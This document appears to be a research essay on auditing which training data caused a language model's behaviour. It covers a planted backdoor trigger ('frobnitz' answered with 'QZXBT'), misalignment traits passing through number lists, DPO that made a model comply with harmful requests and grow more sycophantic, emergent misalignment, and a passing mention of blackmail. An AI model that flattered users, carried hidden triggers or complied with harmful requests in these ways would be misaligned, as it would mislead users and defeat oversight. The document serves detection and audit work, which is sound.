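In one situation on the route, the trained agent brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in that situation and gone off the road, which ended the episode, brought a penalty of 100 and lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. Irfan and colleagues replayed the log with three versions of this experience.

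| Episode 435 in the log | Value of braking left minus value of going straight |
|---|---|
| Experience removed | −1.49 |
| Experience kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Experience and penalty kept | 6.14 |

The event without its penalty adds 0.48 − (−1.49) = 1.97 to the agent's preference for braking left, and the penalty adds another 6.14 − 0.48 = 5.66, about three quarters of the total increase. But removing only the penalty would not have changed the agent's choice, while removing the whole experience would have.

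An auditor can separate an answer from its critique in the same way. The flattering bakery answer corresponds to leaving the road, and the points it lost because of the critique correspond to the penalty. Suppose the model wrote four answers to the baker. The flattering one scored 0.3 but would have scored 0.9 without the critique. The other three scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. In the simple form of GRPO, each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

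| Version of the log | Advantage of the flattering answer | Advantages of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10 |
| Answer removed | None | +0.20, 0, −0.20 |
| Answer kept, critique's deduction removed | +0.15 | +0.15, −0.05, −0.25 |

Without the critique, training would have made the flattering answer more likely. An auditor who only deletes the answer would miss this and could underestimate the critique's effect.

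Irfan and colleagues also examined 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered agents failed. For each, they looked for a small group of bad experiences that would change the fully trained agent's choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. They always found one, and for 25 decisions a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed the choice. Removing ordinary experiences that involved the alternative action in the same situation also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences.

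### Why this doesn't carry over to language models

In a table, each update directly changes one number, so most of the log doesn't affect a given decision. Updates to a language model change weights that it uses for every answer, so any entry might have a small effect on flattery. A developer who had saved every rollout and random choice could replay a language model's log too, but each replay would take as much compute as training on all those rollouts again. Auditors therefore can't search through thousands of possible groups, as Irfan and colleagues could, and have to rely on approximate influence scores.

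The replay is also less meaningful for GRPO and similar methods, which assume that a recent version of the model wrote the answers. If removing an entry changes the model a lot, the replay trains it on answers it would rarely write. The driving agent's update rule, by contrast, works on actions that the agent would not have chosen, and a rule-based teacher took some of the actions in its log.

Even for the driving agent, the exact numbers measure effects with the log held fixed. An agent that had never received penalties would have explored differently, and the teacher would have intervened at different times.

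### A planted trigger in a language model

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether influence scores can find the rollouts that taught a language model a behavior when the cause is known. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with the meaningless string "QZXBT". Training started with ten supervised examples and continued with 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of the total, were the known cause that the scores were meant to find.

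Each group contained four answers, and this version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards:

A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer gets a reward of 8 and the other three get 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The advantages are the same if the first answer's reward is only 0.1. A scathing critique and a mild one can therefore lead to the same update even when the scores are very different.

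Nautiyal confirmed by retraining that the bonus rollouts mattered, though this was in an earlier setup where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing those rollouts lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing on any seed. The supervised examples also contributed, since on one seed about 65% of the prompts still produced QZXBT after the removal. Nautiyal doesn't specify whether the retrained models wrote new rollouts, so the drops could be fixed-log or rerun effects.

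### What the influence scores found

The main influence score measures whether a rollout's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for producing QZXBT. Nautiyal compared it with a ranking by gradient size alone, which would be the same for any behavior. Each method picked as many rollouts as had received the bonus, and the table shows what share of its picks were correct.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
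|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The rate in the first row is more than four times what chance would produce, but ranking steps by gradient size alone did better on two of the three seeds. On those seeds, it also beat the two other influence methods in the test. GRPO calculates advantages from reward differences within a group, so the bonus produced updates by creating such differences, while groups with equal rewards produced none. Both rankings therefore mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something.

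Among rollouts from the first 200 steps, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. No method could have done much better, because Nautiyal had saved one combined gradient for all the rollouts in a step, which made those rollouts indistinguishable. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 55% to 58%.

A second test therefore used a separate gradient for each answer. Because the training logs stored only hashes (short codes computed from the text), Nautiyal had the models from step 100 write new answers. Each method was measured by its AUC, the probability that its scores rank an answer containing QZXBT above an answer to the same prompt without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

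By step 100, 82% to 93% of the answers contained QZXBT, and the model gave unusually low probabilities to those without it. Ranking answers by fluency, meaning the average log-probability of their tokens, worked at least as well as any gradient method on the same answers. For one batch on seed 2, the AUC was 0.724 for fluency, 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for gradient direction.

Nautiyal then used a regression to remove the part of each score that fluency could predict.

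| Seed | AUC for gradient direction | AUC for gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

On seed 1, direction seems to work and gradient size doesn't, while seed 0 shows the reverse. When the same seed 1 model produced a new batch of answers, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from guessing. A researcher who ran this test once could have reached either conclusion. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so on any seed.

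### A lead at the level of tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens with a target built from places where the model had used QZXBT in its answers. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. When the target instead put QZXBT at the start of an answer, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

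QZXBT is only a small part of a long answer, so the rest of the answer can hide its gradient. For the bakery log, this suggests scoring the sentence that praises the plan instead of the whole answer. However, we would expect some similarity between two gradients that come from producing the same token. Flattery can also run through an entire answer, and nobody has shown that the approach works for such behaviors.

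### The checklist and the study's limits

Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist, which the BehaviorTrace software implements. Applied to an audit of flattery, it would require the auditor to:

- show that the influence scores beat a ranking by gradient size alone
- calculate the chance result and the best possible result before choosing a pass mark
- make sure that the stored gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior
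- build the target from flattering passages in real answers, not from a phrase placed at the start of a reply
- compare the scores with fluency and control for it
- repeat the test with several training seeds and several batches of answers

The third item comes from a mistake in an earlier version of the study. The software had kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and did not include the trigger.

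The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. A simple text search for QZXBT would find nearly all the responsible rollouts, so the experiment can't show how useful influence scores would be for a behavior without such an obvious marker. Only the score based on gradient direction was tested on separate answers with fluency controlled, and none of the methods followed the full training run as MAGIC does. The results give good reason to distrust a single impressive attribution score, but they don't prove that attribution in reinforcement learning is impossible.

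### The local framework

Other researchers have reported more success, mostly by using influence scores to improve training. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that usually trains a second network to predict future rewards and limits how far each round of training moves the model. They score each record only for its effect on the current round. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so this avoids the problem of changing data, but the scores don't measure effects on later rounds.

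They tested the scores on six games and simulated control tasks. Removing records with negative scores and repeating the round from the same starting weights usually produced a better agent, while removing random records usually produced a worse one. Filtering in every round reached standard training's best performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. Filtering by those errors worked about as well there as filtering by influence scores, but it didn't improve on standard training in MiniGrid, a navigation task with many more possible situations.

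They also trained the 2.7-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. Filtering out about half of the rollouts gave better results than standard training in less than half as many rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", so an auditor can't use its scores to estimate what would have happened without a critique.

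### RL-IF

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, set out to estimate the rerun effect of removing one record from one update. They follow the resulting small change in the weights, Δ, through the later updates. For update j of a later round,

Δ(j) = A(j) · Δ(j−1) + B(j) · Δ(0)

Δ(0) is the change in the weights at the start of that round, when the model writes its rollouts. The matrix A(j) describes how the update passes on an existing change, and B(j) describes the effect of the altered model writing different rollouts. Setting B(j) to zero gives an estimate of the fixed-log effect.

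To check the estimates, they removed random subsets of records in two simulated walking tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, and retrained 32 times per subset, generating new later rollouts each time. They also removed single records in FrozenLake. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured effects.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
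| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

The walking results are better than TracIn's but still low, close to the 0.184 that TrackStar reached in the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues. The sampling term made no difference in the walking tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that auditors can often leave it out. But these tests covered only two rounds of training, while full training takes 500, so the altered model generated new rollouts just once. In FrozenLake the sampling term seemed to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the two lower correlations have standard errors of about 0.16.

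Whether a record appears harmful or helpful can also depend on how many rounds are considered. In a simulated moon landing, the researchers found records that looked harmful after one round but proved helpful over several. Their filtering method, which scores records over several rounds, needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard training to reach the same performance on six control tasks. On the GPT-Neo toxicity task, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training. The method retrains on the recorded rollouts that remain after filtering, so these gains don't test its predictions about reruns.

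### Whether those tests included the controls

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied a similar filter to language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, keeping only rollouts whose gradients agreed with the gradient from a set of reference solutions. The method did significantly better than the baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The reported errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they don't seem to include differences between training runs.

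| Study | Compared with random removal | Compared with gradient size alone | Controlled the scores for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | In the control tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | In the control tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shu and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Liu and colleagues measured the fluency of their trained model's text. At the same level of toxicity, it was slightly more predictable to a separate language model than text from standard training (median perplexity of 43.4 against 50.5; lower is more predictable). This is reassuring about the text's quality, but it doesn't show whether the influence scores selected rollouts for their toxicity or their fluency.

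Better performance after filtering also doesn't show that a method found the cause of a behavior. The filter may have only removed rollouts with large, noisy gradients, which could be tested by removing the same number of rollouts based on gradient size alone. Some methods save compute by approximating the rerun effect even more loosely. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates the influence of prompts using answers the model wrote before training. This approximation requires the trained model to stay close to the original.

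None of these language model experiments compared the predicted effect of removing particular rollouts with the effect measured in a rerun. For the bakery log, an auditor could make that comparison by removing a group of high-scoring rollouts, continuing training from a saved model, and letting the model write new answers. The auditor would then repeat this with equally large groups, some chosen at random, some by gradient size, and some by fluency.

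## Working back from an unexpected behavior to its cause

The auditor of the bakery log started with a critique and asked what it had changed. In practice, people often start with a model's odd behavior that no log entry mentions, so they have to look for possible causes before they can test any. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, which started when the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

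### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This correlation with the launch didn't show which part of training, if any, caused the rise, because a new release can differ from the last one in its data, its rewards and the questions people ask it.

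The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That option added a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This greatly narrows the search, but it is still a correlation. The prompt might produce mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

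Next, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This is evidence of a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the higher scores, since answers that mention goblins may be livelier in other ways. OpenAI could check this without any training by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in finished answers and scoring them again. The percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the rewards were.

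The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions over training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. That is plausible, but we would also expect parallel growth if something else, such as another reward, had increased the mentions in both conditions.

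OpenAI thinks reusing the models' outputs made the habit stronger. A rewarded habit appears in more rollouts, some of which become fine-tuning data, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This confirms that the model could learn the words this way, but doesn't show how much of the habit came from it.

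OpenAI came closest to a counterfactual test in mid-March, when it retired the Nerdy personality and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But this was a change to the product, so it shows the effect of offering the personality, not of training the model for it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That increase is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, but it is equally consistent with a cause that OpenAI missed.

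### The missing retraining

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblin mentions went away. If later models mention goblins less, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. An experiment with four training runs, or preferably four groups of runs with several seeds each, could separate the two effects. The numbers here are invented and give goblin mentions per 10,000 responses without the Nerdy prompt.

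| | Fine-tuning data unchanged | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | 40 | 25 |
| Nerdy reward removed | 30 | 5 |

In this example, removing the reward alone prevents 10 mentions and filtering alone prevents 15, but doing both prevents 35. Each cause can partly sustain the habit without the other, so an auditor who tested only one change would underestimate their combined effect.

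The auditor would also have to control the system prompt. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Tests with that instruction in place would make GPT-5.5 seem less prone to mention creatures than its training made it. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

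### Why the stated aim would have misled an auditor

The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Someone with only a record of that aim would probably conclude that the model had learned to be playful for users who chose the personality. They would miss the particular words it had learned, and that it used them with everyone else too.

Critiques can mislead in the same way. Suppose a judge gives 9 out of 10 to an answer that calls a software bug a goblin, and the critique praises only the answer's light, unpretentious tone. Training on that score makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin". Comparing the scores of answers with and without the word might expose the problem, but reading thousands of such critiques would not.

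### Traits that pass through unrelated text

OpenAI could search for a word, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found a case with nothing recognizable to search for. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of those lists, which contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a model without the owl instruction produced no comparable shift. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

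More worrying traits pass in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained a student on number lists the misaligned model had generated, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions. Another student, trained on the misaligned model's correct and harmless-looking solutions to school math problems, did so about 8% of the time. Students of aligned teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Neither human inspection nor an AI judge reliably identified the traits in the filtered data. Putting the owl data in a model's prompt, instead of training on it, did not shift the model's preferences toward owls.

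Cloud and colleagues also prove that some transfer of this kind is to be expected. For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's outputs then shift by about JΔ_T, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to imitate those outputs, its weights change by

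Δ_S = η · JᵀJ Δ_T, and so Δ_S · Δ_T = η · ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Except in the rare case where the product is zero, the student's step also reduces the loss that the teacher was trained to reduce. The proof covers only one small step, and it establishes the direction of that step but not its size. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. In the experiments, traits did not reliably pass between models that started from different weights.

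Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how much they can change the model. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training but in 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the original 8.9%. "Artifact" may be too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

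A critique log can easily meet the condition of shared origins, since developers often train a new model on text from an earlier version. If the reviser has an unwanted trait, training on its revisions might pass the trait on even when neither the revisions nor the critiques are related to it.

Influence scores don't depend on what a text is about, so they might identify influential training data that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* For a Qwen model's preference for dogs, training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. EK-FAC separated influential from uninfluential tokens less well for a preference for elephants, and the researchers could not explain such differences. On the largest model, scores for entire lists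 of numbers were nearly useless except for the dog preference. An auditor also has to know which trait to score. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait can emerge as a different trait in the student, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the one the student acquired.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for a trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. A trait of the teacher should contribute about equally to every change, while the skills involved vary from task to task. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

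û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67, and these two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ just divides each average by its variance. This gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

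The researchers then amplify that direction in the model and see what it starts to talk about. In their tests, models brought up the teacher's favorite animal in answers about other things. The formula always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait. The method also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, which a single critique log may not provide.

### Matching changes inside the model

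When the behavior is known but its cause is not, researchers can compare what happens inside the model. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One stage of its training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

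Xiao and Aranguri used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They calculated two kinds of difference, both with the model from before DPO:

v(behavior) = activations on the answer written after DPO − activations on the answer written before it

v(pair) = activations on the accepted answer − activations on the rejected answer

They averaged v(behavior) over 150 prompts and ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely v(pair) matched its direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by an AI judge or by a gradient method. Once the probe was built, ranking the data took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method. *Concept Influence* helps explain why a method that uses so little compute can work, by showing that simple probes approximate influence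 functions aimed at a concept.

The ranking shows only similarity, so the evidence that these pairs mattered as a group comes from the retraining. Many of the pairs appeared to be mislabeled, with a harmful answer marked as the better one. Swapping the labels reduced the behavior by 78%. Dropping every pair that involved any of four of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced it by 84%. But each ranking method picked a different set of four, so the behavior can't confidently be attributed to those four models alone.

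This approach requires examples of the behavior and the model from before and after the training stage. To find behaviors that nobody has noticed yet, Xiao and Aranguri propose grouping test prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their vectors. In one group, the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests even though the labels on the matching training pairs favored refusal. They don't claim that grouping alone would have revealed the role of the format instruction.

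### Causes spread across a dataset

The same kind of probe failed on a behavior closer to the bakery case. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions they could answer correctly and then had the user object. A newer OLMo model switched away from its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

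Reading the preference data does not reveal this. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contain a user correcting a fact, and the model does not give in to a mistaken user in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of the chosen answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones, a slight difference that should discourage sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce the sycophancy.

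A better explanation lies in which models wrote the answers. For about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The reward that best explains such labels is

reward(y) = ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to answer y. DPO therefore pushes the student to resemble the large model wherever it differs from the small one, perhaps including behavior that the training prompts never bring out. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of that ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

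Blank and colleagues came close to a counterfactual by reversing the labels. Students trained on the original labels gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those trained on the reversed labels. But the reversal also taught the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers in every other respect, so it changed more than sycophancy. Larger teachers also tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell which difference the students picked up.

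A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so developers could discard over 70% of the data without reducing the sycophancy. Because so many entries are redundant, the practical remedy is to change the teachers rather than search for bad entries. A critique log might have the same problem when developers use it for preference training, with revisions as the better answers and first drafts as the worse ones. If the reviser is more agreeable than the model that wrote the drafts, the student could become more agreeable even though every critique asks for candor.

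Rosser and Lee found a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained an OLMo model on 25,000 examples, picked seven behaviors that appeared afterwards, and removed the 10% of examples that various methods rated most responsible for each. For nearly all behaviors, this reduced the behavior no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the retrained models used such phrases as much as before. Removing all bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the model's use of bold either. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering reduced.

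Rosser and Lee's methods could find a concentrated cause when there was one. In a control experiment, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, while removing those chosen by a probe lowered it to 2.7% and removing those chosen by an AI judge lowered it to zero. Training only on coding problems also brought out many of the seven behaviors, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them earlier and that fine-tuning only got it to act like an assistant. If so, the cause lies outside the fine-tuning log, like the training gap that Kutasov and colleagues suspect caused the blackmail.

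### Looking for a source in earlier training

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace emergent misalignment back to pretraining. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. A popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens "persona features", internal patterns for villainous or deceptive characters that the model learned from its pretraining text.

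To look for the cause of misaligned behavior, one study used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, some of them easy to interpret. The researchers compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice, and chose about 30 features per model whose activity had changed and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. They then artificially strengthened these features in well-behaved models. One feature, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the feature can control the behavior. However, only about a fifth of the selected features worked, and the test does not show where any of them came from.

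The researchers ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the features. The top pages included many about villains, domination and coercion. Fine-tuning on these pages, reformatted as conversations, never produced clear misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. Training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the pages as inspiration gave a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. The subject matter therefore contributed to misalignment, but its effect depended on the form of the training data.

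Even the successful experiment only shows how such pages can affect a finished model. It doesn't show what effect they had when the model first learned the feature. The link between features and pages is a correlation, as Nautiyal also points out. The models' pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a similar collection and can't tell whether the models ever saw the pages they found. Adding or removing such pages during pretraining would test their effect directly, but the team lacked the computing power.

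## What a training audit can conclude and what records it needs

OpenAI named a likely cause of the goblins without reporting a retraining test. Many auditors will also have no such test to report, because they will run out of time or computing power first. They can still be accurate if they claim only what their evidence supports. The bakery auditor's sentence, "The model stopped praising unsound plans because of critique 4,127", contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

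### A standard of proof

Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses the behavior measure, the number of runs, and the smallest effect that would matter, such as 3 points.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Finding that would refute it | Wording an auditor may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critique stage mattered | Several training runs with the stage and several without it, and a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero | An interval entirely within the margin | "Critique and revision lowered flattery by X points on average." |
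| The content of the critiques mattered | The same comparison between original and generic critiques, with new revisions or scores for each arm | An interval entirely within the margin, or proof that generic critiques would have led to the same trained text and scores | "The critiques' specific content lowered flattery by X points more than a generic request did." |
| The reason a critique states is what the model learned | New cases where the reason and its rivals predict different answers, on which models trained with the original critiques follow the reason more often than models trained with generic ones | The models follow a rival rule, such as finding fault with every plan | "The model's answers fit the stated reason better than the rivals we tested." |
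| Entry 4,127 mattered | An estimate from a method that has predicted the results of retraining on this log | Proof that the entry changed no trained text or score | "We estimate that the entry lowered flattery by X points. We did not confirm this by retraining." |

An audit that fails to find an effect doesn't refute the claim that the critiques caused the change. Suppose the original critiques beat the generic ones by 4 points, runs differ by 3 points as before, and the auditor uses 2,000 test plans. With three runs per arm, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 11 points. That range includes both zero and an effect larger than anyone expected, so the auditor should report the question as open. With 20 runs per arm, the interval would run from 1.4 to 6.6 points and support the claim.

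### The bakery entry, audited

With the invented results from earlier sections, 20 runs per arm and a few more invented numbers, the auditor could replace the original sentence with this:

> Critique and revision lowered the share of unsound plans that the model praises from 30% to 10%. Rewriting without critiques accounts for 14 of these 20 points. The critiques' specific content lowered flattery by 4 points more than a generic request did (95% interval 1.4 to 6.6). The models also flatter less about poems and job applications, which fits the reason many critiques state. But they wrongly find fault with 21% of sound plans, compared with 8% for models trained with generic critiques, so they may partly have learned to be harsh. Critique 4,127 made its revision more likely to mention the rent (19 of 20 attempts with it, 12 of 20 without). We estimate that this critique lowered the model's flattery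 by 0.003 points, but we did not confirm this by retraining. All the retraining results are averages over runs, and the released model may differ from them.

This sentence is much duller than the original, but another auditor could check every number in it. If the critiques' 6 points were divided equally among 20,000 entries, each would account for 0.0003 points. The bakery entry, critique 4,127, is about ten times as influential as that average, but the model would still have turned out almost the same without it.

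### Records to keep

| Record | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| Full text of every prompt, answer, critique and revision | To rerun the reviser and compute gradients |
| Discarded entries and the rule for discarding them | To find out whether critiques affected training by selecting the data |
| The judge's full output in order, with scores before and after any rescaling | To tell whether a different critique could have changed the score |
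| Exact training strings and masks | To tell whether a critique was a target, context or missing |
| Data order and the contents of each batch | To replay the run and follow one entry's effect through later steps |
| Seeds | To repeat random choices, and to show how many seeds the developer tried |
| Checkpoints | To continue training from just before an entry |
| Versions, prompts and temperatures of the reviser, critic, teacher and reward model | To generate new revisions and scores under the original conditions |
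| Hardware and software versions | To explain small differences in a replay |
| Every interruption, restart and abandoned run | To make sure that the log describes one run, and that nobody has hidden the others |

A hash can confirm that a text hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. Nautiyal could not score the original rollouts for this reason. The developer should therefore keep both the text and its hash.

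Restarts can damage an audit without anyone noticing. One of Nautiyal's runs had resumed an interrupted attempt from a mid-training checkpoint, which mixed the files of two runs, but it still passed a simple check that training had happened. Nautiyal caught the problem by checking that each run started without old checkpoints and that its number of rollouts equaled steps × batch size × answers per prompt (16,000 for a full run).

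Continuing a training run exactly requires more than a copy of the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes checkpoints that also contain the optimizer's running averages and step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

Text takes up much less space than checkpoints. At 10 kilobytes per entry, the whole bakery log would take up 200 megabytes. One checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights needs about 80 gigabytes, if the weights take 16 bits each and the optimizer stores two 32-bit averages for each weight. A developer might reasonably keep all the text and only some of the checkpoints.

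### Misleading audits without false data

An auditor can mislead people even with a complete and genuine log, for example by trying several attribution methods and reporting only the one that gives the answer they want. Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between different families of methods across all the model families and sizes they tested, so switching to another model is unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose four independent methods each label 5% of entries "highly influential". An entry with no special influence has a 1 − 0.95⁴ chance, or about 19%, of getting the label from at least one method. In a log of 20,000 entries, about 3,700 would get it this way.

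Reporting one seed can mislead just as badly. Nautiyal trained three models with identical settings, and the planted word appeared in answers to 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 test prompts. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Even when the true effect is zero, an auditor who trains five pairs of models and reports only the best pair will find an effect of about 5 points on average, which is larger than the effect of the critiques' content in the bakery example.

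The auditor could also test only the behaviors that improved and miss those that got worse. In the bakery audit, a report on flattery alone would leave out that the models had started criticizing sound plans. Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI had a real trade-off of this kind, in which the attack success rate fell but so did the quality of conversations.

Developers can also choose a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

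Preregistration removes much of this freedom. Before any retraining, the auditor writes down the claim, the measures (including ones that might get worse), the attribution method, the seeds, and the result that would count against the claim. The auditor gives this plan to someone the developer doesn't control, and later reports every run in the plan, including failures.

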